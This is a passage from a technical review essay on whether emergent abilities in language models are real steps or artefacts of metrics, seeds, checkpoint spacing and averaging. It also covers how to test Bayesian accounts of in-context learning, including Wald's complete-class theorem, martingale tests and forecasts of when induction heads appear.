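### How a score can create a step

Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability q¹⁰. As q rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99, the score rises from 0.001 to 0.35 to 0.90. The model improved most between the first two measurements, but a reader who sees only the score would conclude that it had no ability at the first. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that widely spaced measurements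 add to the effect, because they don't show the curve in between.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that these abilities seem to appear suddenly because of the metric researchers choose. According to Quanta Magazine, they rescored addition problems by how much of the digit sequence a model got right, and the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. Both papers compared models of different sizes, but the choice of metric has the same effect when comparing checkpoints of one model.

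The argument explains many jumps but not all. Zhao and colleagues note that about 8 per cent of the most abrupt tasks in the BIG-Bench benchmark still looked emergent in Schaeffer and colleagues' own analysis. A smooth measure can also show progress when a model has not become better at the task. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues this for multiple-choice questions. If a model gives each of four options a probability of 0.01 and later gives each 0.25, its loss on the correct option falls from 4.6 to 1.4 nats, but it has only learned to answer with one of the options. The Brier score, which sums the squared errors of the probabilities, has a similar flaw. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75, while one that always puts everything on option A averages 1.5 if the correct answers are evenly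 spread. The first model scores much better even though neither model's answers depend on the question.

Even a continuous measure, such as the probability of the correct token, can show a step. If that probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand and then to one half, its plot looks flat until the end, although the loss falls by 6.9 nats in the first part and 6.2 in the second. A Bayesian step arises the same way, because the log odds rise in a straight line while the probability jumps. The Bayesian step is still real, since the model uses the probability to make predictions, but a plot of the probability cannot show whether there was gradual progress before the step.

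Some jumps still appear when the scale changes. For example, Howe's copying advantage in Pythia is measured in nats and still jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. A logarithmic time axis, which compresses late training, doesn't explain every case either. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several statistics bend sharply at the same point on a linear time axis.

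### When some runs learn and others don't

A jump can be real in every model and still mislead us about the effect of model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small transformers at each size, with only the seed varying among networks of the same size. For one task, they trained 200 networks per size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. For a second task, they trained 250 networks per size to count upwards from one number to another.

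At many network sizes, the results of the addition task had two peaks. Some networks could add the longer numbers and others failed, with few in between. As the networks got larger, the most common result jumped from failure to success. The average accuracy and the share of networks that scored above 20 per cent rose more gradually.

A made-up example shows how gradually changing odds produce a breakthrough. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent at five model sizes, and a network scores 90 if it learns the skill and 2 if it doesn't. The average over many seeds climbs steadily from about 11 to 81. A researcher who trains one network per size will see a single jump from 2 to 90 more than half the time, and the jump could fall between any two neighbouring sizes. Zhao and colleagues could pick seeds from the same experiment that gave either a smooth curve or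 a sudden one.

They checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had produced the two peaks by using a continuous measure instead, the highest loss on any token in the answer. The peaks remained. This check was necessary because converting log odds to probabilities can by itself split one group of runs into two. If the log odds of a right answer form a single broad peak across runs, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3, almost half the runs have a probability below 0.1 or above 0.9.

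One change in the addition task was abrupt even across the whole population of networks. No network succeeded with fewer than three layers or with only one attention head per layer, but at the next size up a group of networks did. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. This minimum was well below the size at which most seeds succeeded, so a study with one network per size would probably have overestimated it.

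The evidence from real language models is less direct. Pretraining dozens of large models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models, randomized the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained them further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They did this 80 times for each mixture with the smaller model, which has half a billion weights. With 5 per cent exam questions, almost every copy scored near zero. With 10 per cent, the copies split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20 per cent, all of them reached about that score or better. The split also appeared in the loss. But the groups differed mostly in whether they had learned to answer in the required format, and the copies shared nearly all their pretrained weights, so the experiment is weak evidence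 about how a full training run acquires knowledge.

The third experiment is closer to the Bayesian theories because it involves two competing rules. Networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit both rules: move the first auxiliary verb, or move the main one. Only the second rule is correct in English. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training text also included sentences that the network only had to copy, and these favoured one rule or the other. When 10 per cent of them favoured the correct rule, some of the 80 seeds produced networks that followed the wrong rule entirely, and others produced networks that got 80 to 100 per cent right. The average also jumped, from near zero to about 80 per cent, so the odds of success changed sharply between neighbouring mixtures. Smoothly changing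 odds therefore explain these curves less well than the addition curves.

### The same ability at different times

Zhao and colleagues compared fully trained networks. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same randomness during training in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using the public Pythia runs with ten seeds at each of five sizes. In one test, they gave the model a string of numbers, then the same string without its last token. They counted the ability as present once the correct token was the model's most likely next token.

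Runs acquired the ability at widely different points in training. All ten runs acquired it at 160 and 410 million weights, but some smaller models never did. Larger models acquired it earlier on average. The accompanying article *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026) points out that runs of the same size ended with similar training losses. This is evidence against defining an emergent ability as one that appears once pre-training loss falls below a certain level, a proposal described in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025).

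Each of these dates comes from a single prompt. Baherwani and colleagues found that arrival times also differ between prompts for the same task, which is partly why they used one prompt at a time. Some of the scatter may therefore reflect when a model starts applying copying to one particular string rather than when it learns to copy.

To find out what had changed, they took the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that solved a prompt and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. Inserting the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the gain. The earlier checkpoint therefore lacked mainly the right attention patterns, and the rest of it was nearly ready to solve the prompt. They chose the heads for their effect on the same prompt, which could exaggerate the result. In the 410-million-weight models, the sets of heads for different copying prompts overlapped about five times as much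 as expected by chance, though most heads were not shared.

In one of these models, the probability of the correct token stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 0.6 between neighbouring checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues treat this as evidence against a scoring artefact. It rules out a scoring threshold, but for the reason given above, the probability may have been rising for a long time while still very low. The loss in nats would show whether it was.

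They also built a task in which the correct attention pattern is known. The network receives 16 random bits and must output 16 more, each of which encodes whether the number of ones among s particular input bits is odd or even. The loss on each output bit stayed flat and then dropped. In the drop they examined, two heads narrowed their attention to the correct bits at the same time. When they biased the attention towards the correct pattern from the start, the plateaus disappeared.

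The hardest patterns were those with s near 8. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits from 16 and 12,870 ways to choose 8. By the same reasoning as for the parity task of Michaud and colleagues, an ideal learner would need about 9 examples for s = 3 and 14 for s = 8. A learner that tried patterns one by one would need 23 times as long for s = 8 as for s = 3. The network could learn patterns with s = 3 but made almost no progress with s = 8 in 10,000 steps. The waiting time therefore seems to depend much more on search than on accumulating evidence, unless the network's prior heavily penalizes larger patterns.

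### What the scatter means for a Bayesian theory

An exact posterior depends only on the prior and the data, not on the random seed. A Bayesian theory must therefore explain why results vary between seeds.

One possibility is that each run is a random draw from the posterior, which would also explain the split results of Gibson and colleagues. The share of runs with a skill would then equal the skill's posterior probability, so the scatter between runs would depend on the complexity penalty. With a penalty of 500 nats, that share rises from 10 to 90 per cent within about 1 per cent of the waiting time, so all the seeds should acquire the skill at almost the same time.

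If instead a tenth of the runs have a skill by step 10,000 and nine-tenths by step 40,000, the log odds at those steps are −2.2 and +2.2. The straight-line formula then gives a penalty of only 3.7 nats, which implies that about one run in 40 would have the skill before training began. The penalty can be larger if evidence counts for less as training goes on, as Wurgaft and colleagues assume. With α = 0.5 it is 6.6 nats, but that still implies that about one untrained network in 740 can already do the task, which is implausible for copying a string of numbers.

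If each checkpoint were an independent draw from the posterior, a skill should come and go during training. At even odds of having the skill, a model would lack it at about half the checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues found that models did not go back to a wrong answer once they had the right one. A sampler that rarely switches between solutions would also keep the skill, but then the time at which the skill appears would depend on how the sampler moves as well as on the posterior.

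The scatter could also come from differences in the data. Baherwani and colleagues attribute it to the starting weights, but van der Wal and colleagues explain that the seed in the Pythia runs also changes how the text is packed into batches, so two runs have seen different text at any given step. In a Bayesian learner, this cannot explain much scatter unless the skill depends on very few examples. If a learner needs 500 uses of a skill, chance differences in how often the text requires it shift the arrival time by about 4 per cent. For the shift to be typically 50 per cent, the learner would have to need only about four uses.

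A third option is to give each seed its own prior, since some starting weights may lie closer to the right attention pattern. This is plausible, and it would fit the finding that more attention heads speed up learning on the synthetic tasks. But unless the theory can calculate each prior from the starting weights, it has one adjustable number for every run.

To separate these explanations, researchers could train many networks on identical text in the same order from different starting weights, then keep the starting weights fixed and vary the order. Changing the learning rate would show how much the optimizer contributes, because the exact posterior does not depend on it. On present evidence, the optimizer looks like the main source of the variation in when capabilities appear, though the Pythia runs cannot prove it.

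### Checkpoints, averages and change points

A curve can't show what happens between checkpoints. Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and Baherwani and colleagues place each arrival at the midpoint of its interval, so a date can be wrong by up to 500 steps. For a jump near step 50,000, the interval is only 2 per cent of the waiting time, so the curve does show that the change was fast compared with the plateau. For the early jump that Howe measured, the interval is almost half the waiting time, so a slow rise could produce the same curve.

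Averaging can hide steps in the curves. If ten runs each improve in a single jump, but the jumps are spread evenly from training step 10,000 to step 100,000, their mean appears to rise gradually over that period. Averaging over prompts or tasks has the same effect. This probably explains why van der Wal and colleagues, who mostly averaged over whole benchmarks, found such consistent development across the Pythia seeds, while Baherwani and colleagues, who looked at one prompt at a time, found so much scatter.

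Van der Wal and colleagues also divided each run into phases with a five-state statistical model of the weights, much as Elgaar and Amiri did. In the models with 160 million weights, the boundaries fell near steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, and varied by less than about 2,000 steps between seeds. However, the researchers set the number of states in advance, and the boundaries need not coincide with the points at which a model acquires an ability.

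Smoothing blurs steps as well. A moving average over five checkpoints turns a jump between two neighbouring checkpoints into a ramp five intervals long. It also makes neighbouring points more alike, which can make random noise look like waves or plateaus.

Automatic searches for change points can make the opposite error and find steps where there are none. A method that looks for shifts in the average can cut a steady slope into segments, because the later part of a slope always has a different average from the earlier part. *The Ignition Index* (2026) applies such a method to a measure of internal activity at 19 Pythia checkpoints and reports a change at training step 256, where the average rises by 67 per cent. Ten of the 19 checkpoints lie at or before that step, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the way through training. A method that treats the checkpoints as evenly spaced gives this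 early period about as much weight as the rest of training.

The risk of finding a false step grows with the number of curves searched. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) searches for change points across many kinds of grammar test and interprets each one as a qualitative transition in the model. If the search has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on each curve, a study of 60 gradual curves will find about three false transitions on average, and 95 per cent of such studies will find at least one. Running the same search on simulated gradual curves, with the same noise and spacing between data points, would measure the false-alarm rate.

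### When the choice of test decides the shape

The choice of test can make learning look sudden or gradual. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, studied a single training run of OLMo-2, a model with a billion weights, at 37 checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart. He trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish two kinds of sentence based on the model's internal activity.

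For one probe, the sentences differed in a single loaded word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". For another, the moral difference depended on context: lying to one's parents to protect a brother, or to humiliate him. The remaining two covered positive and negative adjectives, and correct and incorrect grammar. He dated each distinction to the first checkpoint where accuracy averaged 70 per cent across the layers:

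| Distinction | Reaches 70% at step | Final accuracy | Accuracy from the words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded word | 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| Positive or negative adjective | 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| Moral difference in context | 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
| Grammar | 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

Reblitz-Richardson describes the first two curves as step-like and the others as gradual. The dates may simply reflect how hard each test is. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier that sees only which words occur, without any help from the model, and the easier a distinction is for that classifier, the earlier its date in the table. He acknowledges that the order alone therefore can't distinguish stages of learning from differences in test difficulty.

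The fixed threshold adds to the problem. Measured from chance at 50 per cent, a score of 70 is less than halfway up the curve for loaded words but about three-quarters of the way up for moral context. A context probe trained instead on three types of sentence and tested on a fourth passed 70 per cent by step 3,000, which was 2,000 steps sooner than the original probe, although the model and checkpoints were the same.

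The contrast in shape is also weaker than described. Accuracy on loaded words was about 59 per cent in the untrained network, between 73 and 76 at step 1,000, and 94 at step 4,000. At least half of the supposed jump therefore came after step 1,000.

Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much noise he had to add to the model's activity before the probe failed. This tolerance fell from 18.3 to 4.7 between steps 4,000 and 36,000, while accuracy stayed flat. However, a fixed amount of noise does more damage where the activity is weaker, and the decline disappeared once he rescaled the noise to match the strength of the activity in each layer.

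### What a curve must include

Before anyone tests a theory of stages on a training curve, the data should include:

- The loss in nats on the tokens that need the skill, next to any accuracy score, with the level that a simpler predictor would reach. Without that level, nobody can tell a plateau from a failed test.
- Several checkpoints inside the change. With a penalty of 500 nats, a Bayesian switch near step 1,000 would last only about 18 steps, so a checkpoint every 4 or 5 steps would be needed to see its shape.
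- Separate, unsmoothed curves for individual runs and prompts, from enough seeds to show whether the results have one peak or two. The starting weights and the order of the text should vary separately.
- A count of how often the training text has called for the skill by each checkpoint, since Bayesian theories make predictions about evidence and not about steps.
- A rule for identifying a stage, fixed before looking at the curves and tried on gradual curves as well.

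## Telling an explanation from a flexible fit

A Bayesian theory can match even a carefully recorded curve only because it has enough adjustable parts to match almost any curve. The strength of a good fit as evidence depends on what the modeller was free to change and which results would have counted against the theory.

### The modeller's choices

The strategy theory of Wurgaft and colleagues is a good example because they describe their choices openly. They took two predictors from earlier studies, checked that their own networks moved between them, and then built the theory on those two. In regression they also considered a predictor that always gives the average, but left it out because it soon fell behind the other two. For Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues needed four predictors. Choosing the predictors after looking at the networks removes one way the theory could have failed.

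The measure of where a network stands between the two predictors assumes that the network's outputs lie on a line between theirs. Wurgaft and colleagues reset any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. They say this was fairly rare, but those are the values that would reveal a third predictor.

The complexity measure involves more choices, because the length of a program depends on what counts as part of it. The measure leaves out the software library that both programs use, but counts the whole table of urns, after compression. Yet the urns presumably came from a pseudo-random number generator, as simulated data usually do. A program that stored the generator's starting number could recreate the urns and would hardly grow with D. The literal Kolmogorov complexity of the memorizing predictor is therefore small even for thousands of urns. The penalty in the formula instead measures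 the length that remains after standard compression. That may be a good guide to what is difficult for a transformer, but it doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

The conversion from training steps to evidence could give the theory the most freedom. Suppose a network's weight on the memorizing predictor is 0.10, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.90 at four checkpoints. With a complexity penalty of 10 nats and a loss gap of 0.01 nats, a Bayesian learner would have exactly these weights after 780, 915, 938 and 1,220 effective examples. Any rising curve can be a posterior if the modeller can choose how much evidence each step provides. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this by requiring a power law and using the same three parameters for all 11 training runs in a map. But they refitted the parameters for each of the 72 maps, giving 216 fitted numbers in total.

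### Almost any sensible rule is Bayesian for some prior

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald proved a result that makes it a weak claim merely to call a learner Bayesian. Suppose an urn contains either 80 or 20 per cent red balls, and a learner has to guess which after seeing one ball. These are the four possible rules:

| Rule | Errors if the urn is 80% red | Errors if the urn is 20% red | Prior probabilities of the 80% urn that justify the rule |
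|---|---|---|---|
| Guess 80% after a red ball, 20% otherwise | 20% | 20% | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Always guess 80% | 0% | 100% | 0.8 or more |
| Always guess 20% | 100% | 0% | 0.2 or less |
| Guess 20% after a red ball, 80% otherwise | 80% | 80% | None |

The last rule in the table does worse than the first for every urn. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well for every possible source and better for at least one, so the last rule is inadmissible. Wald's complete-class theorem implies that every admissible rule is the best rule for some prior. Being the best rule for some prior is a weak requirement, since a learner who always guesses 80 per cent ignores the evidence and still counts as Bayesian.

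The theorem assumes a fixed set of possible sources and a fixed penalty for errors. Its simplest form also assumes that the number of sources is finite and that the learner may choose between rules at random. With infinitely many sources, some admissible rules are only limits of Bayesian ones. For example, under squared error, no proper prior makes the sample average the best estimate of a normal distribution's mean, but the best estimate gets arbitrarily close to the sample average as the prior widens.

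The theorem means that finding some prior under which a network's behaviour is optimal is not much of a discovery. It does not show that all trained networks are Bayesian, because they may be inadmissible.

The claim becomes informative once the prior is set by something other than the behaviour it is meant to explain. If the learner who always guesses 80 per cent has a prior of 0.9, it should change its guess after two non-red balls in a row, and with a prior of 0.99 it should change after four. A modeller who knows the prior beforehand can predict which will happen, but one who chooses the prior afterwards can explain either result.

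### Two meanings of "non-Bayesian"

Raventós and colleagues called generalization to new tasks non-Bayesian relative to the prior fixed by their experiment, which was the set of tasks in the training mixture. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the question should be under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, and they assume a prior that favours simple predictors. Both groups can be right because they use different priors.

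At least one result could have counted against the second reading, though this is less obvious. For a given mixture of tasks, a network could memorize throughout, generalize throughout, switch from generalizing to memorizing, or switch from memorizing to generalizing. The formula allows the first three but rules out the last, because the memorizing predictor has the lower loss on the training tasks and so its odds can only rise as training continues. The networks showed the three permitted patterns, so the formula passed a test it could have failed, though not a very demanding one.

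The broader claim, that networks are Bayesian under some simplicity prior, is harder to refute. When compressed program length failed as a measure of simplicity in some classification maps, Wurgaft and colleagues adjusted it by hand. When some networks stopped short of full memorization, they acknowledged that their assumptions do not cover this deviation, but still cautiously concluded that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian. Both responses are reasonable while a theory is new. But if each failure only leads to a new measure of simplicity or a new condition on training, no experiment can count against the claim.

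Another result from Raventós and colleagues suggests a way to test program length as a measure of simplicity. They also trained networks on tasks drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a normal distribution. With enough tasks, the networks learned the best predictor for that distribution, which is no longer ridge regression. Ridge regression is probably the shorter program. If program length sets the prior, and the difference in length is large enough to matter, networks should pass through a ridge stage first. The theory could predict the length of that stage in advance, and a network that skipped it would be evidence against the measure.

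### The same argument in psychology

Wurgaft and colleagues take their approach from rational analysis, a method in cognitive science that explains behaviour as a good solution to the learner's problem given the learner's limits. The psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticized such explanations in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011). As Wu recounts, they called for researchers to explain the representations and learning processes that Bayesian inference assumes, including where the hypotheses come from.

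Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis went further in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012). They argued that modellers can adjust priors, likelihoods and the penalties for errors until a model fits, and that Bayesian models rarely predict behaviour better than simpler non-Bayesian ones. Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied in the same year that the critics had misunderstood how researchers use Bayesian models and had not compared the approach with specific alternatives. Griffiths and colleagues saw Bayesian inference as a framework for stating theories, with experiments testing the particular models built within it.

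This reply is convincing, but it supports only the models that pass such tests. Priors also don't have to be arbitrary. Wu describes work by Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum in which a learner uses observations of several categories to learn what to expect of a new one, so the prior for one task comes from evidence about others.

Researchers who study neural networks also have less excuse for using an adjustable prior, because they can record everything a small transformer is trained on and train it again from scratch on different data. A psychologist cannot record everything a child has heard, or raise the same child twice.

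### Sequences on which the predictors disagree

Different rules can give almost the same answers on sequences from the training tasks, so a close match there may not show which rule a network follows. Suppose the training mixture contains two urns, with 20 and 80 per cent red balls. After 100 draws, 80 of them red, the memorizing predictor gives another red ball a probability of 0.80 and the generalizing predictor gives 0.79. If 52 of 100 draws from a new urn are red, the memorizing predictor still gives 0.80, but the generalizing predictor gives 0.52.

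Raventós and colleagues used this kind of separation in regression. They tested networks on new tasks that lay between pairs of training tasks. Near the midpoint, where the new tasks differed most from the training tasks, a network trained on 32 tasks did about as badly as the memorizing predictor, while one trained on 32,768 tasks matched ridge regression.

They also checked whether a large enough set of training tasks makes the memorizing predictor equivalent to ridge regression. With about a million tasks, they increased the number of hidden values per task from 8 to 32. The memorizing predictor moved away from ridge regression, but the networks stayed close to it. So the networks weren't generalizing merely because the training tasks covered all the possibilities.

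Classification tasks can test memorization and generalization separately. If the item to be labelled does not appear in the list, copying a label from the list doesn't help, and only a network that has memorized the item can answer. Wurgaft and colleagues used such sequences to measure memorization. Only the generalizing strategy works when the item is new but appears in the list with its label. A theory that predicted the scores on both kinds of sequence would be much harder to dismiss than one fitted to ordinary training sequences.

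The length of the test sequence also matters. Gibson and colleagues calculated that, in the Markov chain task, the pair-memorizing predictor is close to its best after about 100 states, while the pair-generalizing predictor takes about 10,000 to do comparably well. A test on very long sequences would therefore not show the difference between them.

### The martingale test

Researchers can also test for Bayesian inference without guessing the prior. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests the martingale property, which holds for every Bayesian learner that treats the order of the examples as irrelevant. Such a learner's predictions should not change on average when it generates more examples itself, because those examples contain no new information.

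Suppose a coin has landed heads three times in four flips, and the learner began by treating every bias as equally likely. It now gives heads a probability of 4/6, or 0.667. Imagining another head would raise that to 5/7, and imagining a tail would lower it to 4/7. Weighted by how likely the learner thinks each result is, the average is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 0.667, the same as before. If the learner overreacted to an imagined head and moved to 0.80, the average would be 0.72, so imagined flips alone would make it more confident in heads on average.

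Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion weights, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Each model saw a set of examples and then generated many possible continuations. The researchers compared these with continuations from a Bayesian reference model:

| Data | Examples shown | Examples generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips with a 30, 50 or 70% chance of heads | 50 | 25 or 100 | Mostly passed over 25 flips, except GPT-4 on two of the coins; more failures over 100 |
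| Numbers from a normal distribution | 100 | 50 | Clear failures by every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients described in words, with or without a symptom and a disease | 80 | 40 | Failures by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models reported |

On coin flips, GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 but worse than the larger GPT-3. Falck and colleagues suggest that the extra training that makes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 follow instructions may be the cause.

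They also measured whether each model became more certain as it saw more flips. This matters because a learner that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 passes the martingale test without learning anything. For a Bayesian learner, four times as many flips should roughly halve the spread of its estimates. The estimates of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 narrowed too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few flips. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

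Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in large language models is Bayesian. This conclusion is too broad if "Bayesian" includes learners that allow for order to matter, as it does in most text. A Bayesian learner that allowed for the coin changing over time could fail the test. Small errors also accumulate. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of error at each flip, 22 per cent of 25-flip continuations and 63 per cent of 100-flip continuations will contain at least one. The researchers expected this and relied mainly on short continuations, so the models' failures on normal data are stronger evidence than their failures over 100 flips.

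The test concerns inference within a prompt, so a failure does not show that training acquires strategies in a non-Bayesian way. A network that followed the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues exactly could also fail, because the formula blends two predictors with a weight that is set in training and fixed throughout the prompt. A full Bayesian average would also update the weight after each ball. After six red balls in ten draws, for example, an equal blend for the two urns with 20 and 80 per cent red balls gives a red ball a probability of 0.6740 on the next draw, but its average prediction for the draw after that is 0.6725. This small drift shows that the outputs of the "hierarchical Bayesian" formula are only approximately Bayesian.

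### Later tests

The models that Falck and colleagues tested all date from 2023 or earlier, and later work has mostly extended the method. *Position* (2025) examines networks trained on artificial data from a known prior. In an exploratory test, the spread of their predictions shrank slightly over the first few self-generated examples, which violates the martingale property, and then stayed stable. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) proposes a way to stabilize a language model's predictions so that they satisfy the property. If that works, a model can pass the martingale test because of something researchers added after training, and passing would be weak evidence about how training works.

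Other papers apply the idea to different kinds of behaviour. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether a model's initial belief predicts the direction in which that belief will shift during reasoning, which should not happen in a Bayesian learner. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) turns the property into a formal statistical test for networks that choose between actions with uncertain rewards. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) starts with the more basic requirement that the probabilities a model outputs for related events be consistent, since there is little point in comparing contradictory probabilities with a posterior.

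### Acting like a Bayesian

A model can also make Bayesian choices without using Bayes' rule to compute them. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The user has fixed but hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price.

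The study compared three versions of Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights: the original, one trained to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant, and one trained on the user's true choices. The imitator agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84 per cent of the time and the version trained on true choices 69 per cent, while the original was close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. When the imitator disagreed with the assistant, it gave an average probability of 52 per cent to the assistant's second choice and 17 per cent to its last. For the version trained on true choices, the figures were 48 and 26 per cent.

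The researchers also shuffled the earlier rounds, which should make no difference to a Bayesian learner. Accuracy did not change significantly in either trained version. This test alone would therefore not have distinguished the two versions, even though one was much closer to the Bayesian assistant.

Probes recovered the assistant's beliefs about the user more accurately from the imitator's internal activity than from the third version's. But the accuracy of the recovered beliefs didn't predict how closely either model's choice probabilities followed the assistant's. Transferring beliefs from the imitator to the third version raised its agreement with the assistant, but not to the imitator's level. The imitator therefore seems to use Bayesian beliefs to some extent, without fully following the steps of Bayes' rule.

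"Bayesian" has a definite meaning in this experiment because the researchers specified the assistant's prior in advance. But the imitator acted like a Bayesian because they trained it to. The original model performed near chance, which suggests that ordinary pretraining does not reliably produce this behaviour.

### A stronger test

*Learning Source Structure* (2026) describes a procedure that removes much of the modeller's freedom. It specifies the prior completely, calculates the Bayesian prediction for each number of observed tokens, and then compares that prediction with a transformer's loss and response to controlled interventions. It treats Bayesian inference as a reference that the network may or may not match.

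Researchers could test the strategy theory in a similar way on urns. Before training the test networks, they would list the predictors, including simpler ones such as a constant guess, and choose the complexity measure. They would fit α, β and γ on mixtures of up to 64 urns, then freeze them and record their predictions for 128 and 256 urns. The predictions should cover both new urns and training urns, with prompts short enough that the predictors give different answers. The researchers should also state in advance how large an error would count as failure.

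The theory also needs a rival with similar freedom. Wurgaft and colleagues showed that their formula fits worse without α or β, but this compares it only with weaker versions of itself. A simple rival would be

log odds = a log N − b log D − c.

It also has three adjustable parameters, but it includes neither the loss gap nor the complexity of the predictors. If it predicted the new conditions equally well, the Bayesian terms would not have improved the predictions. Two formulas with three parameters each can still differ in flexibility, so researchers should fit each one to curves generated by the other. A formula that fits both sets of curves well is too flexible for a good fit to be strong evidence for it.

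Finally, researchers should change a quantity that matters in the theory. For example, they could build a mixture of 256 urns from a much smaller set by rotating the colours, so that an urn with 50 per cent red, 30 per cent blue and 20 per cent green also appears as 50 per cent blue, 30 per cent green and 20 per cent red. This makes the table of urns easier to compress, and the researchers can choose the urns so that the loss gap stays the same. If α and β are both 0.5 and the compressed memorizing program is a quarter as long as before, the formula predicts that the network will switch to memorization after about a quarter as many steps. The rival predicts no change, because its only inputs are N and D.

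An earlier switch would be evidence for the complexity term over the rival, but a network might also learn a regular table faster for reasons unrelated to a prior. The researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the data the same and slowing the gradient on the weights that support one strategy, as Gibson and colleagues did. The Bayesian formula with frozen parameters predicts that this will not change the timing of the switch, while an account based on training speed predicts that it will.

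## Forecasts made before a capability appears

A few researchers have tried the demanding test of fixing a formula before checking it on new networks. Nearly all of their forecasts concern induction heads, and most do not use Bayes' rule. The researchers also forecast different things, so success with one kind of forecast is weak evidence that another kind will succeed.

The least ambitious forecast is the order in which a model will acquire abilities. Liu and colleagues found similar orders in different models, so the order in one model could be used to predict the order in the next. This works only if some tasks are easier or more common than others. When Baherwani and colleagues trained small networks on 16 outputs designed to be equally hard, networks with different random seeds learned them in different orders.

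One can also forecast how much more data an ability needs when the task changes. Lavie and colleagues did this for copying in longer sequences, and their trained networks roughly matched the forecast. Of the forecasts for induction and its parts, this is the only one derived from a Bayesian posterior. However, it gives the size of the dataset needed, not when the ability will appear during a training run.

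Researchers could also forecast the probability that a model will acquire an ability in a new training run. Baherwani and colleagues measured this probability after training but did not forecast it for a new model size. Even their measurements are uncertain. At 160 million weights, models learned to copy strings in all ten runs, which is consistent with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent.

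The most useful forecast would be the time at which an ability arrives in a particular run. Three studies attempt this for induction.

### Dating induction from the training settings

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, asked whether the settings of a run determine when induction heads form. They trained models with 50 million to 350 million weights on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size B, which is the number of sequences in each step, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens in each sequence. They also measured public Pythia models with up to 7 billion weights. Their date for induction is the step at which the best head's attention to the right earlier token starts to climb. The dates roughly follow

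steps = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

Model size made no significant difference. The formula's predicted dates had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed ones, but its constants were estimated from the same runs, so this measures how well the formula fits those runs and doesn't test it on new ones. In each of six settings, three seeds gave similar dates.

The formula can also have sizeable errors despite a correlation this high when the settings vary so widely. Pythia uses batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, for which the formula predicts that induction will appear at about step 390. But induction was still absent at step 512 in the five Pythia models that Howe measured.

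The formula is empirical, but it bears on the Bayesian account. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of training steps by 23 per cent, so the model needs about 1.55 times as many tokens. The Bayesian learner would need no extra tokens, and the two-weight network would need twice as many, so the model falls between them.

Aoyama and colleagues also varied how many passages contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made the attention score climb faster but didn't significantly change when the climb began. Under the log-odds formula, halving a skill's frequency should double the wait. The result is only weak evidence against that prediction, because it comes from a handful of settings and the trend was in the expected direction. With less repetition, the score also reaches any given level later because it climbs more slowly.

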